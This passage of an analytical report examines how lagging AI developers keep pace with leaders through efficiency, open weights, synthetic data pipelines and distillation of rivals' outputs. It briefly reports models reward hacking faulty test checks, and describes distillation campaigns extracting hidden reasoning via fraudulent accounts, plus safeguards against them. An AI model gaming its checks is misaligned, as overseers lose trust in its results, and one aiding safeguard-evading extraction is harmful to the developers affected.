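Barnett counted only the experiments in each method's original paper, leaving out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and everything closed developers keep secret. His results therefore show that a follower has the resources to come up with ideas, but not that it has the resources to sort the good ones from the bad. Lourie and colleagues partly address the sorting problem. They found reliable trends in small models that one chip can train in under an hour, although small errors grow when researchers use those trends to predict the performance of much larger models.

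### Whether scarcity makes followers inventive

A developer short of compute has more reason to save it. It may also be more willing to take risks, because its training runs are many times smaller than a leader's and it loses less when one fails. DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time, because each layer sends a token to only a few of its 257 specialised parts, or experts. The model stores earlier text in compressed form to save memory, and DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with short 8-bit numbers.

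One of DeepSeek's solutions worked around the slow connections between its H800 chips, which exchange data less than half as fast as H100s. Sending tokens between experts on different chips could have taken longer than the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the work so that a token's experts tended to be on chips with fast connections, and so that chips kept calculating while data was being sent. The resulting model performed significantly better than the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which took about twice as much compute.

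DeepSeek had therefore become more efficient than Meta, a much richer company, but probably not more efficient than the leaders. Epoch AI judged in early 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leaders in software. Google had developed the Transformer and OpenAI had developed reasoning models, though neither company was short of compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, and a leader that adopts them can train an even larger model for the same money. Scarcity helps explain how followers stay close with so few chips, but to overtake a leader through efficiency, they would have to find large savings and keep them secret.

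### Fewer papers and changing policies on open weights

Leading developers now publish much less about their methods than they did before GPT-4. Meta and Alibaba have each reversed their policies on open weights more than once.

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 | Open release promised |
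| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| September 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at release |
| October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | Open |
| November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed |

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but the company turned to closed ones after it reorganised its AI research. It partly returned to open models in August 2026, when it released a small model for laptops and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 (Mint, *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*). When Meta published *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) in October, it already had a newer model. It hadn't said whether it would open that one, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

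Alibaba has commercial reasons to keep its best models closed. Jordamøn connects this to the company's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, since customers can only use a closed model through Alibaba's own service. But in July Alibaba promised open weights for Qwen 3.8, and The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* suggests that it did so partly to slow the momentum of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Four months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised only smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

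Followers lose little when one developer closes its models, because they can use the best open model no matter who makes it. When Alibaba withholds the weights of its flagships, for example, followers can still use Moonshot's, as long as Moonshot keeps publishing them. Followers would lose much more if all the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, because the best American open model is about three months further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one.

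## Closed pipelines for synthetic data

Open weights give a follower a finished model, but not the data that produced it, which developers now often make with AI models.

### How a developer makes synthetic data

For a coding model in 2026, the process usually goes like this:

1. The developer collects tasks or has a model write them. A common source is an old fault in public software, together with the change that fixed it.
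2. A strong model attempts each task several times.
3. An automatic check grades every attempt. Tests can check a program, proof-checking software can check a mathematical proof, and another model can grade a report against a list of requirements.
4. The developer throws away the failed attempts, and often the tasks that were too easy.
5. It trains a model on what is left.
6. The improved model attempts harder tasks, and the cycle repeats.

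A model can improve by training on its own output, even without a stronger model to learn from, if the developer checks that output and keeps only the successes. For example, if a model solves 60 percent of its tasks, a training set made only of those solutions is better than the model's average work.

Reinforcement learning needs no stored examples, but if all attempts at a task get the same score, the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. They heard that developers who are behind tend to use supervised fine-tuning on stored examples of successful attempts, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

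Developers also make synthetic text for pretraining. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia had Google's open model Gemma 4 translate English documents into twelve Indian languages and score each translation from 0 to 100. Nvidia kept those that scored at least 75 and had Gemma rewrite the others and check them again. Nvidia warns that a model judging its own translations may favour them.

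### Two coding datasets

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) gives unusually full figures for one dataset. The company took tasks from three public collections, and most of the tasks involved fixing bugs in open-source software. It then had Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder attempt each task four or eight times.

| Quantity | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 51,201 |
| Attempts | 258,134 |
| Attempts that passed the tests | 155,144 (60%) |
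| Text the model read | 452 billion tokens |
| Text the model wrote | 2.9 billion tokens |
| Cost of generating the attempts | $130,000 |

The cost works out to 84 cents for each example kept. About 95 percent of the money was spent on processing input, because the model rereads the whole record of its work at every step. Together AI then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the successful examples, and its score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 23.0 to 59.4 percent. At six operations per parameter per token, three passes through the 6.7 billion tokens of training data would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, a thousandth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1.

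The cost was low partly because other people had already built the tasks. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built their own in *daVinci-Env*. They started with 572,114 proposed changes to public Python programs. For each one, AI agents tried to set up a working copy of the program and tests that failed before the change and passed after it. This produced 45,320 environments for $891,000, or about $20 each.

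The team spent another $576,000 having Zhipu's GLM-4.7 attempt the tasks and selecting the best examples. They kept successful attempts only from tasks the model had solved once or twice in four tries, which removed tasks that were too hard or too easy. About 13,000 examples remained, at a total cost of $113 each. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.4 percent, slightly more than Together AI's, with a twelfth as many examples. The comparison is rough because the two teams started from different base models, but it suggests that picking tasks of the right difficulty can make up for a much smaller dataset.

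### What training environments cost

An environment is a simulated setting and the actions a model can take in it. A task adds an instruction and a way to grade the result. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave these prices, except the figure for simple website copies, which comes from SemiAnalysis.

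| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would come to several million dollars.

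Using a task can cost more than buying it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that a model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at \$15 per million tokens, and that the developer uses the task in five training runs:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 \times 5 = \$2{,}400.$$

They conclude that developers should pay for good tasks, since poor ones waste expensive compute. Their company sells such tasks, and their figures were a projection for the following year. The $15 is the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, and running the model costs its developer less. But even at a fifth of their figure, the compute would cost as much as many tasks do.

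Estimates of total spending on RL environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, while Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* puts Anthropic's spending with coding and computer-use vendors at tens of millions of dollars. Even $1 billion is about a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so the price of environments is a much smaller obstacle than that of compute for developers trying to catch up.

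### The argument for divergence

The argument that synthetic data will widen the gaps has three premises:

1. Much of the progress in AI comes from better data, and not only from more compute or better algorithms.
2. Better models make better data, by enough for a lead to grow with each cycle.
3. Rivals can't see or buy the data and the method.

### How much progress comes from data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that people often credit algorithms or scale with gains that came from data. His example is Qwen3, which is much stronger than Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design and training setup. But Qwen3 was trained on far more text, so data quality can't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI points out that models improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is a more likely cause than algorithms that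 help only at larger scale.

Patel and Han's experiment for the Dwarkesh Podcast also found that data had contributed more than model design. But most of their datasets were different selections from the same crawl of the web, and they didn't test synthetic data. In Gundlach and colleagues' account of algorithmic progress, data selection and everything else they hadn't measured together contributed only about a factor of three over eleven years. They judged models by how well the models predict text, though, and better data may help more with answering questions and doing tasks.

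Nvidia tested synthetic data more directly in experiments for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), in which it continued training partly trained models for 100 billion tokens and measured the effect of adding new data. Adding mostly synthetic legal data raised the average score on a collection of legal tasks from 64.6 to 74.7. Synthetic questions on many subjects raised the score on the GPQA science questions from 30.8 to 41.9, but barely changed the average in mathematics. Nvidia had modelled the synthetic questions on the public training examples of existing benchmarks, so the gains on benchmarks may be larger than the gains in general ability.

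ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* credits post-training with the whole improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, because the two share a base model. Post-training also uses compute and better methods, so that improvement is an upper limit on what the synthetic data contributed. Private synthetic data probably does contribute to the leading developers' progress, but nobody outside those companies can say how much.

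### Whether better models make better data

A model that solves a fraction $p$ of its tasks needs $1/p$ attempts, on average, for each success. If a leader's model solves half of its tasks and a follower's solves a fifth, the leader needs two attempts for each example and the follower needs five. The follower can produce as many examples as the leader by using two and a half times the compute.

Extra attempts may not help on the hardest tasks. In one of Together AI's three collections, Qwen3-Coder solved 62.9 percent of tasks on a single attempt and 80.3 percent within eight. If every task had been equally hard, eight attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been faulty, but some were probably too hard for the model, and those produced no examples. A better model could have learned from them, so the leader's advantage is greatest on the tasks that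 matter most for training the next model.

These are also the tasks on which the check matters most. Suppose a check accepts every correct attempt and 5 percent of the wrong ones. The share of wrong answers in the training set is then

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{p + 0.05\,(1-p)}.$$

The share of examples that are wrong rises from 3 percent when the model solves 60 percent of tasks to 71 percent when it solves 2 percent. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 to 3 percent, so developers do train on tasks this hard.

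Real checks often have faults. Fu and colleagues found a task that required a program's full version code, although its tests also accepted the first seven characters. Models can exploit such faults, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. Some models have found the answer to a coding task by looking up later versions of the same software. Checks can also reject good work. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-Bench Verified after finding serious problems in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks it examined.

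How long the gains continue therefore depends on the subject. Proof-checking software almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a model can keep learning from harder and harder theorems. No such check exists for tasks like making a slide deck or planning a trip. Vendors hire experts to break these tasks down into requirements, sometimes more than a hundred per task, and a better model only partly replaces the experts. Mercor, a large American vendor, pays its experts about two thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Followers can hire experts too, which makes it harder for a leader to use its better model to keep widening the gap.

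Fu and colleagues saw no sign that gains in coding were levelling off. Their models' scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training added about the same number of points. Returns still diminished, because each further point took more training than the last.

### Model collapse

If training on their own output made models worse, the leader's cycle would eventually stop by itself. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found this decline in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next model, and repeated this for several generations. The text got worse with each generation and ended in repetitive nonsense.

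Rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and each model writes 1,000 documents for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37,$$

and once the fact is gone, later models can't recover it. When the team kept a tenth of the original data in every generation, the decline was much smaller.

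Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't throw away their old data. They analysed a simple statistical model in which the first generation has an error of $c$. If each generation's data replaces the last, the error after $n$ generations is $nc$, which grows without limit. If the new data joins the old, the error is at most

$$c\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,c \approx 1.64\,c,$$

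because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

Neither paper's main experiments filtered the output for quality, which developers now do routinely. Nvidia has since used synthetic data on a far larger scale without collapse. It generated 2.8 trillion tokens of text in Indian languages for Nemotron 3.5 and released them publicly. In one stage of training, it mixed a small selection of this text with natural text in those languages and nine times as much of its earlier training data. Scores on five tests in Indian languages rose by 5 to 10 points, and Nvidia found no decline in English.

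So model collapse is avoidable and unlikely to stop a careful leading developer. Patel and Han point out that it is still unclear how far synthetic text can extend a limited stock of real text.

### How secret the pipelines are

Developers have been moving more of this work in-house, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain. But they still buy from vendors that also serve their rivals. ChinaTalk found at least nine American vendors that sell data to Chinese developers. Some of these developers reportedly buy the same products as OpenAI and Anthropic because they expect those products to be good. The six largest Chinese developers reportedly spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, though this figure covers all kinds of data work. The trade may grow,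 since Mercor plans to open an Asian office to win more customers, including Chinese ones, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

Leading developers can easily afford exclusive rights. At $1,000 each, 10,000 tasks cost $10 million, or $40 million to $50 million on exclusive terms. Anthropic spent that much on compute in less than half a day in the third quarter of 2026. But exclusive rights don't cover what the vendor learned while building the product. A vendor whose first copy of a program rewarded the wrong behaviour can avoid that mistake when it builds a similar copy for a rival. Vendors can also leak data. Huxiu reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a leak of four terabytes.

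Knowledge of which data to use is harder to buy than the data itself. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers have blacklisted some suppliers after tests showed that their data was a mess. A leading developer that has run thousands of such tests knows which tasks help, in what proportions and at what stage of training, and no vendor has all of that information. The third premise therefore holds better for the whole training recipe than for the data that goes into it.

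### Published pipelines

Some developers also publish their training data and methods. Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra's weights with its training data, recipes and environments. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes NeMo Gym, the company's open collection of environments. According to Dataconomy, the start-up Prime Intellect runs an open hub of environments for smaller developers. Ai2 published the data and code for Olmo 3. Epoch AI reports that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens.

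Some developers train on synthetic data that other companies made. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on a synthetic dataset that Nvidia generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models. A developer that is behind can therefore benefit from good synthetic data without having a strong model of its own.

The table compares two models trained on published coding data with two stronger ones, using the scores that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

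| Model | What its developer published | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI's 32-billion-parameter model | Training examples | 59.4% |
| Fu and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter model | Environments and the method of building them | 66.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Weights | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Neither weights nor data | 81.0% |

The first two results are impressive for small models and modest budgets. But the test is public, it contains faulty tasks, and it covers the kind of work open models do best. On CAISI's private coding test, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was six times as wide.

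Nvidia reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, was about as accurate as Kimi K2.6 and other open models. That puts it roughly six months behind the closed frontier. The later Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 51.78 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, but Nvidia's main comparison included only open models. Amazon's Ergo was the best American open model in early December, so Nemotron 3.5 Super must be at least as far behind the frontier as Ergo.

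Secret data can't explain all of this gap. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about $7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. That is less than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Published pipelines show that a developer can match good open models without secret data, but they don't show how good a model the same recipe would produce with a leading developer's compute.

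### Data from users

A company that runs a popular coding agent also has real data from its users. Its records can contain what a user asked for, what the agent did, how the user corrected it, and whether the user kept the result. These records supply realistic tasks and human judgements of quality that tests can't capture, because several programs might pass the same tests even though a good engineer would accept only one.

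Together AI points out that open coding datasets, including its own, leave out the messages real users send while an agent is working. A model trained only on such data might cope badly when a user interrupts or changes a request.

Followers can buy some of these records. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of a user's behaviour, and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. A million records of user behaviour would therefore cost $150 million to $440 million. The owner of a popular agent collects such records while serving paying customers, and can use them if those customers allow it.

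This could strengthen a leader, since a better model attracts more users, whose records help improve the next one. But the advantage goes to whoever has the users, which isn't always the developer with the best model. Barber and Denain give the example of Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor and can build training tasks from its users' data. Companies that don't train models can sell their data to any developer. Huxiu describes the founder of a profitable AI app who asked a friend at DeepSeek where the technology was going. The friend's advice was to give up the product and sell the data.

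## Training on a rival's outputs

Every answer a model gives a customer is a possible training example for a competing model. A leading developer that sells access to its model therefore gives up part of its data advantage, even if it keeps its training data private.

Suppose a follower's model solves a hard task once in 50 attempts and the leader's model solves it once in two. To get one correct solution, the follower can run its own model 50 times or buy two attempts from the leader. Even if each of the leader's attempts costs ten times as much as the follower's, buying is less than half the price. The leader could make its answers less informative, but that would also hurt its paying customers. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) study this trade-off, in which outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate.

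A customer sees less than the original form of distillation required. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Google researchers proposed in 2015 that a student model should learn to match all of the teacher's probabilities, which for language means minimising

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v),$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. A customer usually sees only the token $y$ that the teacher picked, so the student has to minimise $-\log p_S(y)$ instead. If the teacher picks tokens according to its probabilities, the two quantities are equal on average. The visible text therefore teaches the same lesson with more noise, and the student needs more of it. Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, describes today's practice as simply another source of synthetic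 data.

### Distillation with and without permission

Developers routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). OpenAI's tools let business customers do something similar. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's licence. It describes adversarial distillation as often covert and often a breach of the developer's terms.

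OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. According to Lambert, these terms worried American academics and open-model builders in 2022 and 2023, but the worry faded in 2024 and no company acted against smaller developers. Toner says that breaking the terms is a contractual violation, and that recreating a competitor's training data might also count as taking trade secrets. But a contract helps only if the seller can identify and sue the customer. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers that use it also break Anthropic's regional restrictions.

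### What passes from a large model to a small one

DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI compares the results by model size on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems; and GPQA, a science test.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
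| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scores close to its teacher, although R1 has about twenty times as many parameters in total. The smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics in MATH, but little of it on the tests of science knowledge and the hardest problems. Its GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because each question has four options and guessing would score 25 percent.

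The training itself is cheap. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them takes the 32-billion-parameter student

$$6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 8 \times 10^{20}$$

operations, or less than a five-hundredth of R1's main round of reinforcement learning. The student learns from finished solutions, so it skips most of the trial and error that produced them. It still needs a good pretrained model to start from, and Alibaba had already paid for that.

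### Whether this closes a tenfold gap

How much compute distillation saves depends on the test. In Epoch AI's comparison, the Qwen students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less than those with the same MATH score. The saving on one test is therefore weak evidence of the saving for a general-purpose model.

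There is less evidence on broader ability. Ai2's Olmo 3 combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most its sixfold reduction in training tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. As with Arena's votes, that result could hide a large difference on difficult tasks.

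Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts compute several-fold, but not tenfold. Small models trained this way lose abilities, and distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use. Leading developers can also withhold their best models. A follower that wants good reasoning across many kinds of task still has to build training environments and run its own reinforcement learning.

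Even a several-fold saving shortens the time lag considerably. With effective compute growing about 12.5-fold a year, as estimated earlier, an $s$-fold saving shortens the lag by $\ln s / \ln 12.5$ years. The table applies this to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Compute saving from distillation | Remaining gap in effective compute | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 to 1 | 11 months |
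| 1.3-fold | 7.7 to 1 | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| 3-fold | 3.3 to 1 | 6 months |
| 5-fold | 2 to 1 | 3 months |

A threefold saving would therefore be enough to explain the six-month lag of open models, though copied methods could have the same effect.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported about 190 million more.

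| Developer | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |

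Part of the increase may reflect better detection, since Anthropic strengthened its detection systems during the year. DeepSeek's total is a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it covers only two weeks, and its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average. In the September account, Anthropic also accuses SenseTime, another Chinese developer, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, but doesn't say how many.

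Developers sometimes use exchanges with a rival's model for purposes other than collecting training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help build training environments and study model designs. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also answered some of their own customers with Claude's output. Estimates of how much a student model learns from a teacher don't include these uses of the leader's model as a research assistant and as a product.

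OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had harvested its models' outputs, Just Security reports. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt in July to obtain the hidden reasoning that its models write before answering. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users across two days, and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many succeeded. Google has reported such activity without naming anyone.

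In July, Moonshot denied making Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations in October.

Outsiders can't check the account records behind these claims, but European and American researchers have looked for evidence in the models themselves. They gave several open models 90 questions and compared the results with the hidden reasoning of closed ones. On some prompts, Kimi K3's text was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* A DeepSeek model and Thinking Machines' Inkling showed no such similarity to Opus. The researchers say their work "cannot causally establish distillation". The DeepSeek result doesn't rule out distillation by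 DeepSeek either, since data collected in July could have gone into a later model.

### How much the followers gained

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, argues that distillation matters a great deal. It infers this mainly from the behaviour of the accused companies. They are skilled, short of compute and in fierce competition, so it "would be a remarkable strategic error" for them to invest so much in something that didn't work.

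CNAS also explains how a modest amount of copied data could have a large effect. If a few hundred of the leader's solutions raise the success rate on a hard kind of task from zero to a few percent, the follower's own reinforcement learning can start to work. The follower can then use any capability gained that way to improve the data for its next model. Other Chinese developers can learn from the resulting open model without copying from the leader directly. Because the leader's chips generate the solutions, the follower can also use more of its own chips for other work.

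Other parts of the case are weaker. China has only a small industry for expert-made data and training environments, which CNAS takes as a sign that Chinese developers rely on distillation instead. But they also buy from American data vendors, so they have another source. CNAS concedes that benchmark scores can't settle the question. Chinese models do better on science and coding than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a focus on useful skills would produce that pattern.

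Lambert thinks distillation helps, but doubts that it is crucial. He estimated that the exchanges in the February account contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which may be too high. In Together AI's coding dataset, the model wrote about 11,000 tokens per complete attempt, and each attempt takes many requests. If Anthropic counts each request as an exchange, the true total could be many times smaller. Still, a tenth of Lambert's lower figure would be nearly four times the amount used to distil R1.

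Lambert's better argument is that a rival's outputs are hard to turn into a better model. Researchers have often found that outputs from a particular teacher make a student worse, so using them well is itself a research problem. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model also has to learn from its own attempts, which take most of the compute to generate and which a rival's model can't supply. A rival's model can grade those attempts, and Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. Lambert considered it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek had done this during a live training run, because its access to Claude was spread over so many accounts.

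In February, Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. Anthropic counted 12.1 million in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, but his argument about the number of exchanges no longer does.

Toner takes a position between the two. She told the senators that distillation can let a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but not steal a whole model. She thought it gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they follow so closely. Chinese researchers are inventive in their own right, and American developers also lose secrets through hacking and insiders.

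Her view is the most defensible on present evidence, mainly because nobody has measured the effect directly. As CNAS explains, doing so would mean training the same Chinese base model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Anthropic reports that its own research produced a significant gain in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. But it hasn't said how large the gain was in compute or months, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

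### Defences and what they cost

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures restrict access to Claude's hidden reasoning, block requests that seem designed to extract it, and ban networks of linked accounts.

According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the figure refers to reasoning tokens, of which distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer. They can still collect ordinary answers whenever they have access. Even if the same cut applied to the 190 million exchanges, between 2 and 19 million would remain, and the upper figure is more than Anthropic reported in February. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* adds that Anthropic measured the cut only on its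 own platform, so some distillers may have gone elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, includes a study of whether hidden reasoning is the part worth protecting. OpenAI trained copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. It trained one version on the teacher's exact reasoning and the other on what a customer sees: the final answers, tool use and summaries of the reasoning.

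After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the full reasoning usually scored higher on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it scored higher only when both students could use the most computation tested, and the other student did better with less, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability. The results also suggest that much of the benefit of full reasoning disappears once a follower does its own reinforcement learning, as one would expect from Lambert's argument. However, because both students learned from the teacher, the study doesn't measure the total value of distillation.

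OpenAI has nevertheless made its models' reasoning much harder to obtain. In its automated tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The success rate of a second kind fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

Researchers have also tried to make the text itself less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its words, so that students learn much less from its written reasoning while its own accuracy stays the same. It worked on two sets of mathematics problems. But a follower that notices may change how it trains, which is why Allouah and colleagues treat the problem as a game. In simplified form, the teacher chooses a way of answering, $q$, and the student then chooses its best response, $s$:

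$$\min_{q:\;U(q)\,\ge\,u}\;\max_{s}\;P(s,q),$$

where $P$ is how well the student ends up performing and $U(q)$ is how useful the answers are to customers, which must not fall below $u$. The higher the leader sets $u$, the less room it has to protect itself.

Anthropic's defences against copying already burden honest customers. The company says its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of requests, but that could still be up to 1,000 in every million. Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, and some developers have had to rewrite their software, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Anthropic also says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic and doesn't know how long the defences will last.

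Governments could help where one company can't see a whole distillation campaign. CNAS notes that a campaign may be spread over several developers and cloud companies, and that privacy promises and legal limits restrict what they can tell one another. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Toner favours sharing intelligence about misuse, which would also help against other threats, and warns that stricter measures could make American products less competitive. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg went further in August, defending distillation as an important principle of open-source development and arguing that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage.

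### A test for the months after autumn 2026

The new defences create a natural experiment, because if distillation kept followers close, their lag should grow once they can no longer do it. On the earlier figures, ending a threefold saving would lengthen the lag from about six months to eleven, which would be easy to detect. Ending a 1.3-fold saving would add little more than a month, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between releases.

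There is no sign of the effect yet, but it is too early to expect one. Kimi K3.1 Pro had a shorter lag at release than Kimi K3, but Artificial Analysis was already testing it in October, so Moonshot probably collected most of its training data before the defences took effect. Anthropic introduced its first restrictions for accounts created after 31 August, and OpenAI introduced its own with GPT-6.2 on 17 November. If a follower needs about three months to train a model, the first releases that could show the effect should arrive in early 2027.

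Even then, the lag may grow only gradually. Followers can keep training on the data they already have, which reflects what Claude Opus 4.8 could do but not what later models have learned. They can also collect data from other models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable because its safeguards were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model. A 99 percent cut at one company could therefore leave a follower with nearly as much data as before.

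A longer lag wouldn't prove that the defences caused it, either, because a chip shortage or a burst of releases by the leaders would have the same effect. Comparing the accused developers with other followers would help. If their lag grew from six months to nine while the others' grew from nine to ten, the two extra months would be a rough estimate of how much distillation had been shortening the accused developers' lag.

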